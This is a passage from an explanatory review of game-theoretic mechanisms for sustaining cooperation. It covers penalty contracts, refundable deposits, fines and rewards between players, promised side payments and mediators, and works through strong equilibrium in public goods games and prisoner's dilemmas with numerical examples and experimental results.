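Full contribution is a strict TU strong equilibrium in all three columns, because every other outcome gives every player less than 1.6. But contributing is strictly dominant only with the full penalty. With a reduced penalty, universal keeping is a Nash equilibrium again, because if everyone else keeps, a player gets 1 by either keeping or contributing. Theorem 2 therefore no longer includes uniqueness of the Nash equilibrium.

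The second row shows another effect of a low $m$. When one other player contributes, contributing gives 0.8 and keeping gives 1, so with reduced penalties contributing is not even weakly dominant. If $m$ were above 1/2, two contributors would each get more than 1. Requiring at least three tokens also solves the problem, because contributors then never end with less than 1.

Strictness fails in restricted games where no player can get more than $b_i$. For example, if only one player can still contribute, that player gets 1 whether or not they contribute. Fligler notes that cooperation is then a strong equilibrium but not a strict one, and that the same is true when the players who can still contribute cannot reach the minimum.

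Ties can also occur in restricted games that are strict according to Theorem 2. Suppose three players can each contribute a whole token, half a token or nothing, with $m$ at 0.6. Fligler's suggested values of $\varepsilon$ give penalties of 1.2 for contributing half and 2.4 for contributing nothing. Player 1 can contribute at most half, and the other two contribute everything. Before penalties, player 1 gets 2 from contributing half and 2.2 from contributing nothing. Either penalty would take this payoff below 1, so the cap leaves player 1 with 1 in both cases and no reason to prefer contributing half. Penalties of 0.3 and 0.6 would leave player 1 with 1.7 from contributing half and 1.6 from contributing nothing, which restores strictness.

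### Is signing a dominant strategy?

A contract that solves the dilemma helps little if players would rather not sign it. Fligler claims that signing is strictly dominant if the contract takes effect only when everyone signs. The next table tests this claim in the running example with the full penalty, assuming that players make their dominant choice after deciding whether to sign. Each cell gives the payoff from signing, then the payoff from refusing.

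| Others who sign | Contract binds only if all sign | Contract binds whoever signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0.4, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6, 1 | 1.6, 2.2 |

If the contract needs every signature, signing is only weakly dominant, because it is better when the other three players sign and makes no difference otherwise. Any profile in which at least two players refuse is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. These equilibria are fragile, since a player who sees any chance that the other three will sign does strictly better by signing.

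Fligler reaches the stronger claim by using a different definition. Signing counts as dominant for a player if no coalition that includes the player does better without the contract, and if every strong equilibrium with the contract pays the player at least as much as every Nash equilibrium without it, with at least one strict gain. This definition compares the outcomes of the games with and without the contract, rather than comparing signing with refusing for each choice the others might make.

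Strong equilibrium selects the outcome in which everyone signs. If anyone refuses, each player gets 1, and all four can gain 0.6 each by signing together. Once everyone signs, no group can do better by withdrawing, even if its members coordinate their contributions afterwards. Three players who refused and contributed among themselves would get 1.2 each instead of 1.6, because the fourth would keep the token. Fligler proves more generally that, in the dilemmas the theorem covers, no coalition can do better on its own when all other players are as uncooperative as possible.

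Whether signing is a strict equilibrium depends on whether the analysis includes the contributions that follow. If everyone keeps their token whenever anyone refuses to sign, signing is strict, because any group that withdraws lowers its total payoff. But all four players could also leave the contract unsigned and contribute anyway, for the same total of 6.4, so signing is only a weak TU strong equilibrium across both stages. Signing is still the only strong outcome, since without the contract a player could gain 0.6 by keeping the token.

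If the contract binds whoever signs, whether or not the others do, the signing stage reproduces the original dilemma. A player who stays out while the other three sign gets 2.2, against 1.6 for signing. Fligler recognises this temptation but writes that not signing is not dominant either. In the linear game, not signing is strictly dominant, because it gives a player 0.6 more however many others sign.

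Rules between these two extremes let the contract take effect once enough players have joined. *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment that used such a rule for agreements backed by refundable deposits. If three signatures were enough in the running example, there would be four Nash equilibria with exactly three signers, who would get 1.2 each while the outsider got 2.2. All four are strong in Aumann's sense, because the outsider already has the highest payoff in the game and the signers cannot do better without the outsider. None is TU strong, because the payoffs total only 5.8. In other experiments, McEvoy (2008) found that groups provided significantly more of a public good when an agreement formed only if every subject joined.

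### Who destroys the value?

McEvoy (2025), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, requires enforcement provisions to be effective, meaning that they deter violations, and credible, meaning that someone will carry them out. The penalty formula meets the first requirement, but the second is harder to meet when the penalty destroys something valuable. Fligler notes that an outside agent must be able to collect the forfeited goods, or at least ensure that they are destroyed and no player keeps them.

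Once a player has defected, destroying value helps nobody. After one defection in the running example, the four players have 5.8 between them, and the penalty would reduce this to 5.1. If the signers can cancel the contract by unanimous consent, the defector can offer the other three a total of 0.35 to do so. All four are then better off than if the penalty went ahead, and the defector ends with 1.85, which is more than the 1.6 from contributing. A player who expects this deal will defect. If defectors could always cancel the penalty by paying half of it, the penalty would have to exceed 1.2 to deter anyone. Strong equilibrium does not cover this problem, because its definition treats the penalty as a fixed part of the payoffs.

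One solution is to give the forfeited sum to an outsider, who then has a reason to insist on receiving it. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) argues that free riding creates this kind of role for an outside principal, who can run incentive schemes that do not balance the budget. But an outsider who receives the penalties profits from defection. In the running example, a lone defector loses 0.1 and the recipient gains 0.7, so the recipient could pay a player 0.2 to defect and both would gain. If the recipient counted as a fifth player who could join coalitions, full contribution would no longer be TU strong. The recipient must therefore be unable to make deals with the players.

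Defectors may also be unable to pay, for example when a public good benefits them but brings them no money. Fligler suggests treating the penalty as a debt if all players accept this before they sign. Someone must then have the power to collect it.

### Burning money before the game

Fligler compares losing contracts with the mechanism in Ben-Porath and Dekel's *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (1992). There, a player can destroy some of their own payoff before the game starts, and the loss does not depend on what they do afterwards.

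In their example, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The payoffs are (5, 1) if they choose (U, L), (1, 5) if they choose (D, R), and 0 for both otherwise. Before they choose, player 1 can publicly burn 2 units. Burning and then playing D would leave player 1 with at most −1, which is worse than playing D without burning. If player 2 sees player 1 burn, player 2 therefore expects U and plays L, so player 1 can secure 3 by burning. Playing D without burning yields at most 1, so player 1 has no reason to do that either. Player 2 should therefore expect U even if player 1 doesn't burn, so having the option to burn is enough for player 1 to get 5.

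Both mechanisms work through losses that nobody suffers in equilibrium, but burning money in advance cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma. Ben-Porath and Dekel's result applies when the player's favourite outcome is a strict Nash equilibrium, so it helps players choose between existing equilibria. In the public goods game, a player who burned 0.7 beforehand would still gain 0.6 by keeping the token, because the 0.7 is lost whether or not the player contributes.

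Burning could in principle help in a stag hunt, where the players need only select the better equilibrium, but Ben-Porath and Dekel show that the result depends on who can burn and when. In a stag hunt that pays (9, 9) for joint cooperation and (6, 6) for joint defection, the argument for cooperation fails if both players can burn 1.5 at the same time. Each may believe that cooperation will follow only if they burn and the other does not, so the argument cannot rule out that both burn and then defect. With more than two players who all prefer the same outcome, Ben-Porath and Dekel obtain that outcome only if players signal in sequence and each leaves before seeing what later players do. A losing contract avoids these difficulties because it changes the payoffs directly, so players need not infer intentions from a sacrifice.

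### Refundable deposits

Deposits make a penalty easier to enforce because the defector has already handed over the money. Gerber and Wichardt (2007) analyse a two-stage game in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If everyone pays, the players then choose their contributions, and only those who contribute the agreed amount get their deposits back. If anyone does not pay, the institution returns all deposits and the players play the ordinary public goods game. In the published version, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009), the institution refunds each deposit as soon as the player contributes.

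Players may differ in this model. A unit of contribution costs player $i$ an amount $a_i$ and brings every player $j$ a benefit $b_j$, and the agreement asks player $i$ to contribute $\bar c_i$. Contributing in full is strictly dominant once everyone has paid if the deposit $d_i$ satisfies

$$d_i > (a_i - b_i)\,\bar c_i.$$

In the running example the right-hand side is 0.6, so a deposit of 0.7 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.7. Paying, like signing, is only weakly dominant, and profiles in which at least two players do not pay are also equilibria.

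The institution needs much less power than one that collects fines. It has to hold the money, check contributions and resist demands to return forfeited deposits, and it can require players to prove that they contributed. Gerber and Wichardt therefore recommend deposits for international agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol, where no common authority can punish free-riders, and suggest the World Bank as a possible holder.

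Deposits require more wealth than losing contracts do, because a player must cover the deposit and the contribution at the same time. This limits $\bar c_i$ to $e_i/(2a_i - b_i)$ for a player with wealth $e_i$. In the running example, a player with only one token could commit 0.625 of it. Under a losing contract, a defector still has the token and can pay 0.7 out of it, but someone has to collect the payment. Gerber and Wichardt propose raising contributions in stages, so that each returned deposit can back the next stage. Two stages would bring the total contribution in the example to about 0.86 of a token.

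Running the institution may also cost money. Suppose it keeps 5% of each deposit of 0.7, or 0.035, whether or not the agreement takes effect. Gerber and Wichardt prove that with a small fee there are exactly two subgame perfect equilibria, in which players' plans remain best replies after any earlier choices. Everyone pays the deposit in one and nobody does in the other, and both are strict. The first stage becomes a stag hunt with little risk. Paying gives 1.565 if everyone else pays and 0.965 otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the chance that all the others will pay is above about 6%.

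The two-stage game has no strong equilibrium if there is any fee, however small. If everyone pays and contributes, all four players could gain 0.035 each by skipping the deposits and contributing anyway, so that outcome is not a strong equilibrium even in Aumann's version. If they do skip the deposits, a lone player gains by keeping the token. The joint deviation to skipping the deposits is therefore not self-enforcing, so it would not violate coalition-proofness, but strong equilibrium does not allow it.

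The players must also decide what happens to forfeited deposits. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) studies deposits in games with a known last round. An intermediary must observe everyone's actions and deposits, hold the money, follow a refund rule announced before play and remain solvent. It never returns more than a player has paid in, so the scheme needs no outside funds. A forfeited deposit may go to the other players or to the intermediary, as long as the defector does not recover it. This condition is enough for the paper's result, which concerns deviations by single players. Groups are harder to deter. In the running example, if one other player received the whole deposit of 0.7, that player and the defector could gain 0.2 between them by planning the defection together.

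## Contracts in which players pay one another

Losing contracts deter defection by destroying value. Players can also promise to pay one another, which transfers money without reducing the total. They can promise to reward others for cooperating, or to pay others if they themselves defect. Either kind of promise can make cooperation each player's best choice, but whether it stops groups from defecting depends on who receives the money.

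### Rewards for cooperation

Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, proposed a two-stage "compensation mechanism" for situations in which one party's actions affect another. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player first makes a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. Both players see the offers and then choose whether to cooperate.

Fligler uses a dilemma with unequal payoffs to show a drawback.

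| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (7, 5) | (2, 9) |
| Player 1 defects | (9, 1) | (3, 2) |

Against a cooperator, player 1 gains 2 by defecting and player 2 gains 4. To induce cooperation, player 2 must therefore offer player 1 at least 2, and player 1 must offer player 2 at least 4. Offers slightly above these amounts make cooperation strictly dominant for both. But when both cooperate, both payments are made, and player 1 pays 2 more than player 2 does. The payoffs are then about (5, 7), instead of the (7, 5) from cooperation without payments. Player 1 still prefers this to mutual defection, which gives a payoff of 3. Player 2 could offer 3 and bring both players to about 6, but has no reason to offer more than necessary.

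The problem here is how the gains are divided, since the rewards make cooperation stable. With two players, a Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is TU strong, and payments between the players leave the total at 12.

The division can also prevent an agreement. If player 1 received 6 instead of 3 from mutual defection, player 1 would do better with no offers than with 5 from rewarded cooperation.

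### Fines for defection

Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, studies a game in which each player names a fine that they will pay if they defect while the other cooperates. Nobody pays if both defect, because neither could then reasonably accuse the other. In Fligler's dilemma, fines slightly above 2 for player 1 and 4 for player 2 make cooperation strictly dominant. Both players then cooperate, so nobody pays a fine and the payoffs stay at (7, 5). Fines also work in the variant where player 1 gets 6 from mutual defection, although Qin's conditions rule out rewards there.

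Qin asks which fines the players would choose for themselves. Let $H_i$ be player $i$'s fine, $G_i$ the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and $D_j$ the amount that the other player, $j$, loses when $i$ does so. Qin proves that the fines must satisfy

$$G_i \le H_i \le D_j.$$

A fine smaller than player $i$'s gain from defecting would not deter player $i$. If the fine is larger than player $j$'s loss, player $j$ would rather suffer the defection and collect the fine than have both cooperate. Both limits have counterparts in contract law, where a court may take away the profit from a breach or make the party at fault cover the victim's loss. A fine can satisfy both limits only if a defector gains no more than the victim loses, which means that mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff.

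In some games there is a second condition, that neither player commits to cooperation so firmly that the other can safely defect. In Fligler's game, this leaves only one possible pair of fines, 2 and 4. Suppose player 1 offered 3 instead of 2. Player 2 could then lower their own offer from 4 to 2. Player 1 would still cooperate whatever player 2 did, because cooperating would give player 1 7 instead of 6 if player 2 cooperated, and 4 instead of 3 if player 2 defected. Player 2 could therefore defect, pay the fine of 2 and end with 7 instead of 5.

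The outcome also depends on whether players owe fines when both defect. Suppose two players each hold a token that gives each player 0.6 when contributed, so that each gets 1.2 if both contribute and 1 if neither does. A fine must be at least 0.4 to deter a lone defector, and under Qin's main rule fines between 0.4 and 0.6 work. If fines were also owed when both defect, player 2 could withdraw their own offer, keep the token and get at least 1.4 instead of 1.2, either because player 1 also kept and paid the fine or because player 1 contributed. Under this rule, fines that the players chose themselves could lead them to cooperate only if each token returned at least two thirds to each player.

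### Only money that leaves the coalition counts

A payment from one member of a coalition to another cancels out of the coalition's total. If a coalition abandons full cooperation, the contract therefore deters it only through money that the coalition loses to outsiders. This money consists of the fines that members pay to outsiders and the rewards that outsiders would have paid them for cooperating. If $F_S$ is the sum of these losses, the coalition's total changes by

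$$\sum_{i \in S} \big( u_i(t_S, s_{-S}) - u_i(s) \big) - F_S,$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff before any payments. Full cooperation is a strict TU strong equilibrium if this is negative for every deviation by every coalition.

The coalition of all players has no outsiders, so $F_N$ is always zero. Payments between players therefore cannot make full cooperation TU strong unless it already has the highest total payoff. Losing contracts do not have this limit. In the variant of the suspects' game where a lone confessor gets 25, a penalty of 16 made mutual silence strong even though its total payoff was only 20. If the confessor paid the 16 to the other suspect instead, the pair would still have 26 between them, so they would agree that one of them should confess.

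With three players, it matters who receives the fine. Fligler gives a dilemma in which the payoffs are (7, 7, 11) if everyone cooperates and (16, 5, 3) if only player 1 defects, so the total falls from 25 to 24. The table shows how large player 1's fine must be to deter each coalition from this defection.

| Coalition | Gain before fines | Fine needed if player 2 receives all of it | Fine needed if players 2 and 3 share it equally |
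|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 9 | above 9 | above 9 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 7 | no fine is enough | above 14 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 1 | above 1 | above 2 |
| All three | −1 | none | none |

Fligler sets the fine at 10, which deters player 1 from defecting alone. If player 2 receives the whole fine, the payoffs after player 1 defects are (6, 15, 3). Player 2 can then pay player 1 any amount between 1 and 8 to defect, and both end up better off than under full cooperation. A larger fine would not help, because it would only move more money from player 1 to player 2.

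If players 2 and 3 share the 10 equally, the payoffs are (6, 10, 8). Players 1 and 2 then have 16 between them, still more than the 14 they get from cooperating. Fligler concludes that even an equal split cannot guarantee a strong equilibrium when each fine is just large enough to deter its payer. In this example, however, a larger fine does deter the pair. Half of the fine goes to player 3, so a fine above 14 takes more from the pair than the 7 it gains before the fine. With such a fine for player 1 and fines above 1 for the other two, full cooperation is a strict TU strong equilibrium.

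An unequal split can achieve the same with a fine of 10. Player 1's defection lowers player 2's payoff by 2 and player 3's by 8. If player 1 pays them exactly these amounts, the payoffs are (6, 7, 11). Players 2 and 3 then neither gain nor lose from the defection, so any coalition that includes player 1 bears the whole drop of 1 in total payoff. Full compensation deters every deviation in which a single player defects, provided that the defection lowers the players' total payoff.

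### Equal shares in the linear game

The linear public goods game needs no such tailoring, because a defection harms all other players equally. Suppose that each player who keeps a token pays a fine $f$, which the other $n-1$ players share equally. For each token that a coalition of $k$ players keeps, its total changes by

$$1 - km - f\,\frac{n-k}{n-1}.$$

The last term is the part of the fine that goes to the $n-k$ outsiders. The expression is linear in $k$. At $k=1$ it equals $1-m-f$, and at $k=n$ it equals $1-nm$, which is negative in every linear public goods game. If $f > 1-m$, the expression is negative at both endpoints and so for every $k$ between them. A fine large enough to deter a lone player therefore deters every coalition.

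The table gives the change per token kept in the four-player example. In the third column, the defector pays the whole fine to another coalition member, if there is one.

| Size of coalition | No fine | Fine of 0.7, paid to another member | Fine of 0.7, shared equally | Fine of 1.2, shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.27 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.43 | −0.6 |
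| 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

A fine of 1.2 for withholding a token pays each of the other three players 0.4, exactly what the token would have brought them. Any coalition that withholds a token therefore bears the full social loss of 0.6.

Full contribution is also the only Nash equilibrium when the fine exceeds 0.6. A player's fine depends only on that player's own choice, so contributing is strictly dominant. Rewards work in the same way if each player promises every other contributor one third of 0.7. A player who keeps the token then loses 0.7 in rewards, but a coalition that keeps its tokens loses only the part that outsiders would have paid. Under full contribution everyone pays and receives the same amount, so nobody is worse off than under cooperation without rewards.

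Fines paid to other players are also harder to cancel than penalties that destroy value. A deal to cancel a penalty that destroys value can make everyone better off. No deal to waive a fine could do so, because the other players would lose exactly what the defector saved. Fligler points out, however, that payments between players require an outside agent who can enforce them.

### Fines that depend on what the recipients do

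Contracts can also make a player's share of the fines depend on that player's own conduct. Fligler analyses a three-player dilemma in which the payoffs are (7, 7, 7) if everyone cooperates and (3, 4, 2) if everyone defects. Any player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the others do. If two players defect, they pay their fines to each other, so that the cooperator does not profit too much from their defection. Otherwise, player 1's fine goes to player 2, player 2's to player 3 and player 3's to player 1.

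Suppose every fine is 2. A lone defector then gets 6 instead of 7, so full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. But if everyone defects, each player pays 2 and receives 2, which leaves the payoffs at (3, 4, 2). A player who switches to cooperating stops paying but also stops receiving, because the remaining defectors pay only each other, and ends up 1 worse off. Universal defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium too.

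To remove this second equilibrium, at least one player's fine must exceed the fine they receive by more than 1. The players could agree on such amounts, but someone would have to accept paying a larger fine than they receive. This cannot be true of every player, because each would then pay more than the next player around the circle, which is impossible.

Full cooperation with fines of 2 is a strict TU strong equilibrium, because no single player or pair can raise its total payoff by deviating. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, but not a strong one, since all three players gain by moving to full cooperation together. It is a danger only for players who cannot coordinate that move.

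In the running example, a rule under which defectors pay only each other would be worse. Two players who kept their tokens would exchange fines and still gain 0.2 each, because the money would stay between them. No fine, however large, would therefore make full contribution a strong Nash equilibrium.

### When players can promise anything

Varian's and Qin's schemes limit what players can offer. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2002) let players promise any payments that depend on the players' actions, including the promiser's own. All players announce their binding promises at the same time, and everyone sees them before choosing a move.

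In one example, two players each decide whether to pay 5 for a unit of a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3.

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | (2, 2) | (−1, 4) |
| Player 1 does not | (4, −1) | (0, 0) |

If each player offers the other 2 for contributing, mutual contribution is an equilibrium, and these offers satisfy Qin's conditions. With a wider choice of promises, however, player 1 can do better by promising player 2 slightly more than 1 for every contribution that either of them makes. The extra payment player 1 would then owe for contributing makes it unattractive, despite the reward of 2 from player 2. Player 2 knows this and contributes, because doing so now yields slightly more than 0. Player 1 ends up with almost 3 instead of 2.

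Jackson and Wilkie define a player's "solo payoff" as the payoff the player could secure by being the only one to make promises. With two players, a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the original game survives the promise stage if and only if it gives both players at least their solo payoffs. This condition is also necessary for any other outcome that definite promises can support, but it is not always sufficient. In the public goods example, each player's solo payoff is 3 and no outcome has a total above 4, so the players cannot support mutual contribution. The solo payoffs are also 3 in a similar game where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0, but in that game cooperation is possible.

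Promises can even undo a strong equilibrium. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two players each have three strategies. If both choose their first strategy, each gets 2. If both choose their second, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 0, and if both choose their third, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 3. Any other combination gives both players 0. Both choosing their first strategy is a strict TU strong equilibrium, because the total of 4 is higher than any other and a player who deviates alone gets 0.

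Player 1 can upset the equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 2. Player 1 promises player 2 a large sum if player 1 chooses anything but the second strategy, which commits player 1 to that strategy. Promising player 2 a tiny additional payment for choosing it too then gives player 1 almost 3. Player 2 can do the same with the third strategy. Both solo payoffs are 3, so the equilibrium does not survive. Strong equilibrium protects an outcome against changes of strategy within a game, but these promises change the game.

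With three or more players, the results are much more favourable to cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie prove that players can still support every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, as well as any outcome that pays everyone at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. In the running example, side payments can therefore support full contribution, but they can also support universal keeping, so cooperation is not the only possible outcome.

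The difference comes from how easily others can cancel a commitment. Suppose a player promises a large sum $M$ to each of the others if they choose a certain action. In a two-player game, the other player can cancel this by promising to give $M$ back. In a three-player game, a player who wants to cancel it must give back $2M$ after receiving only $M$. Two players can also make their promises hard to cancel by adding a third party who has no moves in the game. They can then support any efficient outcome that is at least as good for both of them as some Nash equilibrium.

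This advantage depends on players making their promises separately. The two recipients together receive $2M$ and can return all of it, because the payment stays among these three players. Jackson and Wilkie note that under strong equilibrium any $n-1$ players could cancel the remaining player's promises, and the results would look more like those for two players. In many games, the amounts that such groups could demand would add up to more than the players have to share.

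### Committing in small steps

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, try to keep the benefits of promised payments while preventing players from using them to change the game in their own favour. In their example of the problem, two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 at (A, A) and −2 if their choices differ, while at (B, B) player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. Player 1 gains enough at (B, B) to compensate player 2 generously for choosing B. But a promise of 1 is enough to make (B, B) an equilibrium, because player 2 then gets −2 there and cannot do better by switching alone. Player 1 has no reason to offer more, so player 2 would end up worse off than at (A, A).

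Their solution lets players add promises over many rounds, with a cap on how much each can add per round. After each round everyone sees the new promises, and the process continues only if all players agree. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far. In the example, with a cap of 1, player 1 can promise 1 more for (B, B) in each of six rounds, until the payoffs there are (4, 3). If either player departs from this plan, the process stops and both play A. A player who unilaterally leaves (A, A) loses 2, which is more than anyone can offset in a single round, so the threat to return to (A, A) remains credible.

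Geffner and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, this procedure can achieve any division of the highest total payoff that makes every player strictly better off than in some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In their example of an exception, players can leave the original equilibrium without loss. In the running example, a player who alone deviates from universal keeping does lose, so the theorem should allow any division of 6.4 that gives each player more than 1.

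Some of these divisions give a coalition less than it could secure by itself. For example, if one player gets 3.1 and the other three get 1.1 each, those three get 3.3 in total but could secure 3.6 by themselves. The theorem covers only deviations by single players, so it does not guarantee a division in the core. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that players may disagree over how to divide the gain, and suggest an equal split as the default.

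### Do people make the right offers?

Two experiments have tested rewards in two-player dilemmas. Neither tested fines or larger groups, so they provide no evidence about deals between a defector and the player who receives the fine.

Andreoni and Varian ran the first experiment in 1999, with payoffs of (6, 7) for mutual cooperation and (3, 4) for mutual defection. A lone defector got 9 as player 1 or 11 as player 2, and a lone cooperator got nothing. In theory, player 1 should offer 4 and player 2 should offer 3, or 5 and 4 if offers must be whole numbers. Either pair of offers makes the payoffs for mutual cooperation (5, 8), so player 1 again gets less than from mutual cooperation without offers. With offers of 5 and 4, cooperation is strictly dominant. Cooperation rose from 26% without offers to 50% with them.

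In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) chose games in which the right offers create a stag hunt instead. They ran nine sessions with 16 students each, most of whom had high grades or studied mathematics or science. Students played 25 rounds against changing partners within groups of four. Each of the three games had two sessions with offers and one without.

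| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (40, 52) | (28, 24) | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| 2 | (32, 52) | (20, 24) | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| 3 | (44, 36) | (32, 28) | 10.8% | 42.9% |

Offers increased cooperation substantially in all three games. Cooperation was lowest in the third game, where it raises the pair's total payoff by only 20, compared with 40 in the other two. In that game, mutual defection is also consistent with some of the offers that theory predicts.

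In the first game, theory predicts that player 1 will offer 8 to 16 and player 2 will offer 12 to 20. If player 1 offers 12 and player 2 offers 16, the payoffs change as follows.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (44, 48) | (24, 44) |
| Player 1 defects | (40, 20) | (28, 24) |

Mutual cooperation is now a strict TU strong equilibrium and the only strong equilibrium, but mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium. Each player does better by cooperating only if the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Even when the offers were within the predicted range, both players cooperated in only 54% of pairs in the first game, 60% in the second and 29% in the third. The subjects could not talk, so they could not agree to move together to the better equilibrium, as strong equilibrium assumes players can.

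About 68% of the pairs of offers were large enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but some only just met this minimum. If player 2 offers exactly 12 in the first game, player 1 gets 40 from either choice when player 2 cooperates and does better by defecting when player 2 defects. Charness and colleagues also found that the cooperation rate was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when offers exceeded the minimum.

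Equal offers also led to the most cooperation. In the first game, both players cooperated 77% of the time when the offers were within the predicted range and equal. The rate was 52% when the offers brought the players' final payoffs closer together and 40% when they widened the gap. Theories in which people dislike inequality would instead predict the most cooperation when offers narrow the gap. Narrowing it made cooperation more likely among the players who gained from the change, but had no significant effect on those who lost from it.

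## Pledges that take effect only if everyone pledges

Fines and rewards work only if players set the right amounts and somebody enforces the payments. Players can instead leave the payoffs unchanged and make their contributions conditional. In the simplest arrangement, each player pledges to contribute the token if everyone else makes the same pledge, and to keep it otherwise.

Under the core, a player who leaves may lose the others' contributions, whereas under Nash equilibrium those contributions continue. Conditional pledges remove this difference because the others keep the same strategy, pledging, but no longer contribute once somebody has left.

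### A mediator that cannot force anyone

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in papers from 2006 and 2009. Their mediator is a reliable party that plays for those who authorize it, while everyone else plays directly. *Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) describes the mediator as a list giving, for every group $S$ of players who might delegate, the joint choice or lottery it will use for them. Players know this list in advance, so delegating is an extra strategy in a larger "mediated game".

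A strong mediated equilibrium is an outcome that results when everyone delegates to the mediator, provided that universal delegation is a strong equilibrium of the mediated game. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) restates this definition using Aumann's version of strong equilibrium and lets a deviating coalition coordinate through a shared lottery.

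Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which players can delegate their move to a mediator. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and if only one delegates, it defects for that player.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (4, 4) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
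| Player 1 defects | (6, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Player 1 delegates | (6, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |

When both players delegate, a player who leaves gets at most 1, and no outcome gives both players more than 4. Joint delegation is therefore a strong equilibrium, although the original game has no strong equilibrium. Delegating is also safe, because a player whose partner refuses gets the same payoff as from defecting.

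Earlier writers had studied contracts that go ahead only if all players accept them. Ashlagi and colleagues point out that a mediator can also respond to a refusal by acting for the players who accept. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that if any mediator can achieve an outcome, so can one that accepts only the message "play for me".

Computer programs can replace the mediator. In a program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, players submit programs that can read one another's code. A program that cooperates only with an identical copy of itself can sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) note in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* that this setting has a richer set of equilibria than the original game.

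### Which outcomes a mediator can protect

Monderer and Tennenholtz's main existence results concern symmetric games, in which all players have the same strategies and payoffs do not depend on who is who. Tennenholtz summarises two of them:

1. Every balanced symmetric game, meaning one with a non-empty core, has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.
2. Every symmetric game with $n$ players has a $k$-strong mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff if $k!$ divides $n$. If $k!$ does not divide $n$, the game may or may not have a $k$-strong mediated equilibrium.

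Tennenholtz illustrates the second result with the Israeli parliament. It has 120 members, and $120 = 5!$, so a mediator could protect the best outcome of any symmetric game among them against deviations by groups of up to five.

The first result applies to the linear public goods game. Full contribution gives each player $nm$, while a group of $k$ players can guarantee each member at most the larger of 1 and $km$, so the core is not empty.

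The best outcome of a symmetric game may treat players unequally, in which case the mediator can draw lots. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives an example in which $n$ players each choose one of two machines. The first has a cost of 1 for each player if all $n$ choose it, and 0 otherwise. The second always has a cost slightly above 1. Each player prefers the first machine whatever the others do, so all choose it and each has a cost of 1. If everyone delegates, a mediator can send one random player to the second machine and the rest to the first. Otherwise, it sends all who delegate to the first. When everyone delegates, each player's expected cost falls to just over $1/n$.

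Mediators are less effective when players differ. Davis and colleagues also studied jobs of different sizes on machines whose delay rises in proportion to their load. With two players, the best outcome a mediator can support is sometimes about 21% worse than the optimum, even though the mediator has to deter only deviations by single players.

Symmetry without a suitable core is not enough either, as Fligler's three-player game shows. Full cooperation gives each player 8, and any two players get 9 each by defecting together. Suppose that all three delegate and that players 1 and 2 then withdraw. The mediator must have fixed in advance the probability that it defects for player 3 in this case. If that probability is zero, the pair can defect and get 9 each. If it is positive, the pair can cooperate directly, and each gets 8 when player 3 cooperates and 10 when player 3 defects, which averages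 more than 8. So no mediator of this kind can protect full cooperation. The second existence result does not apply, because $2!$ does not divide 3.

A mediator that sees the pair's actions can keep the pair's total from exceeding the 16 it gets under full cooperation. It does this by defecting for player 3 only if both of the others defect, which leaves all three with 0, and cooperating for player 3 otherwise. Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, use "simple" for mediators that know only who has delegated and "informed" for those that also see the other players' actions. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, prove that a natural class of mediators can support fair and efficient outcomes in a very wide class of games, even against coalitions in which some members only break even.

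Peleg and Procaccia trace the idea of punishing a coalition to Aumann, who remarked that a deviating group's "glory would be short-lived indeed" once outsiders responded. Aumann had repeated games in mind, but a mediator lets outsiders respond in a game played only once.

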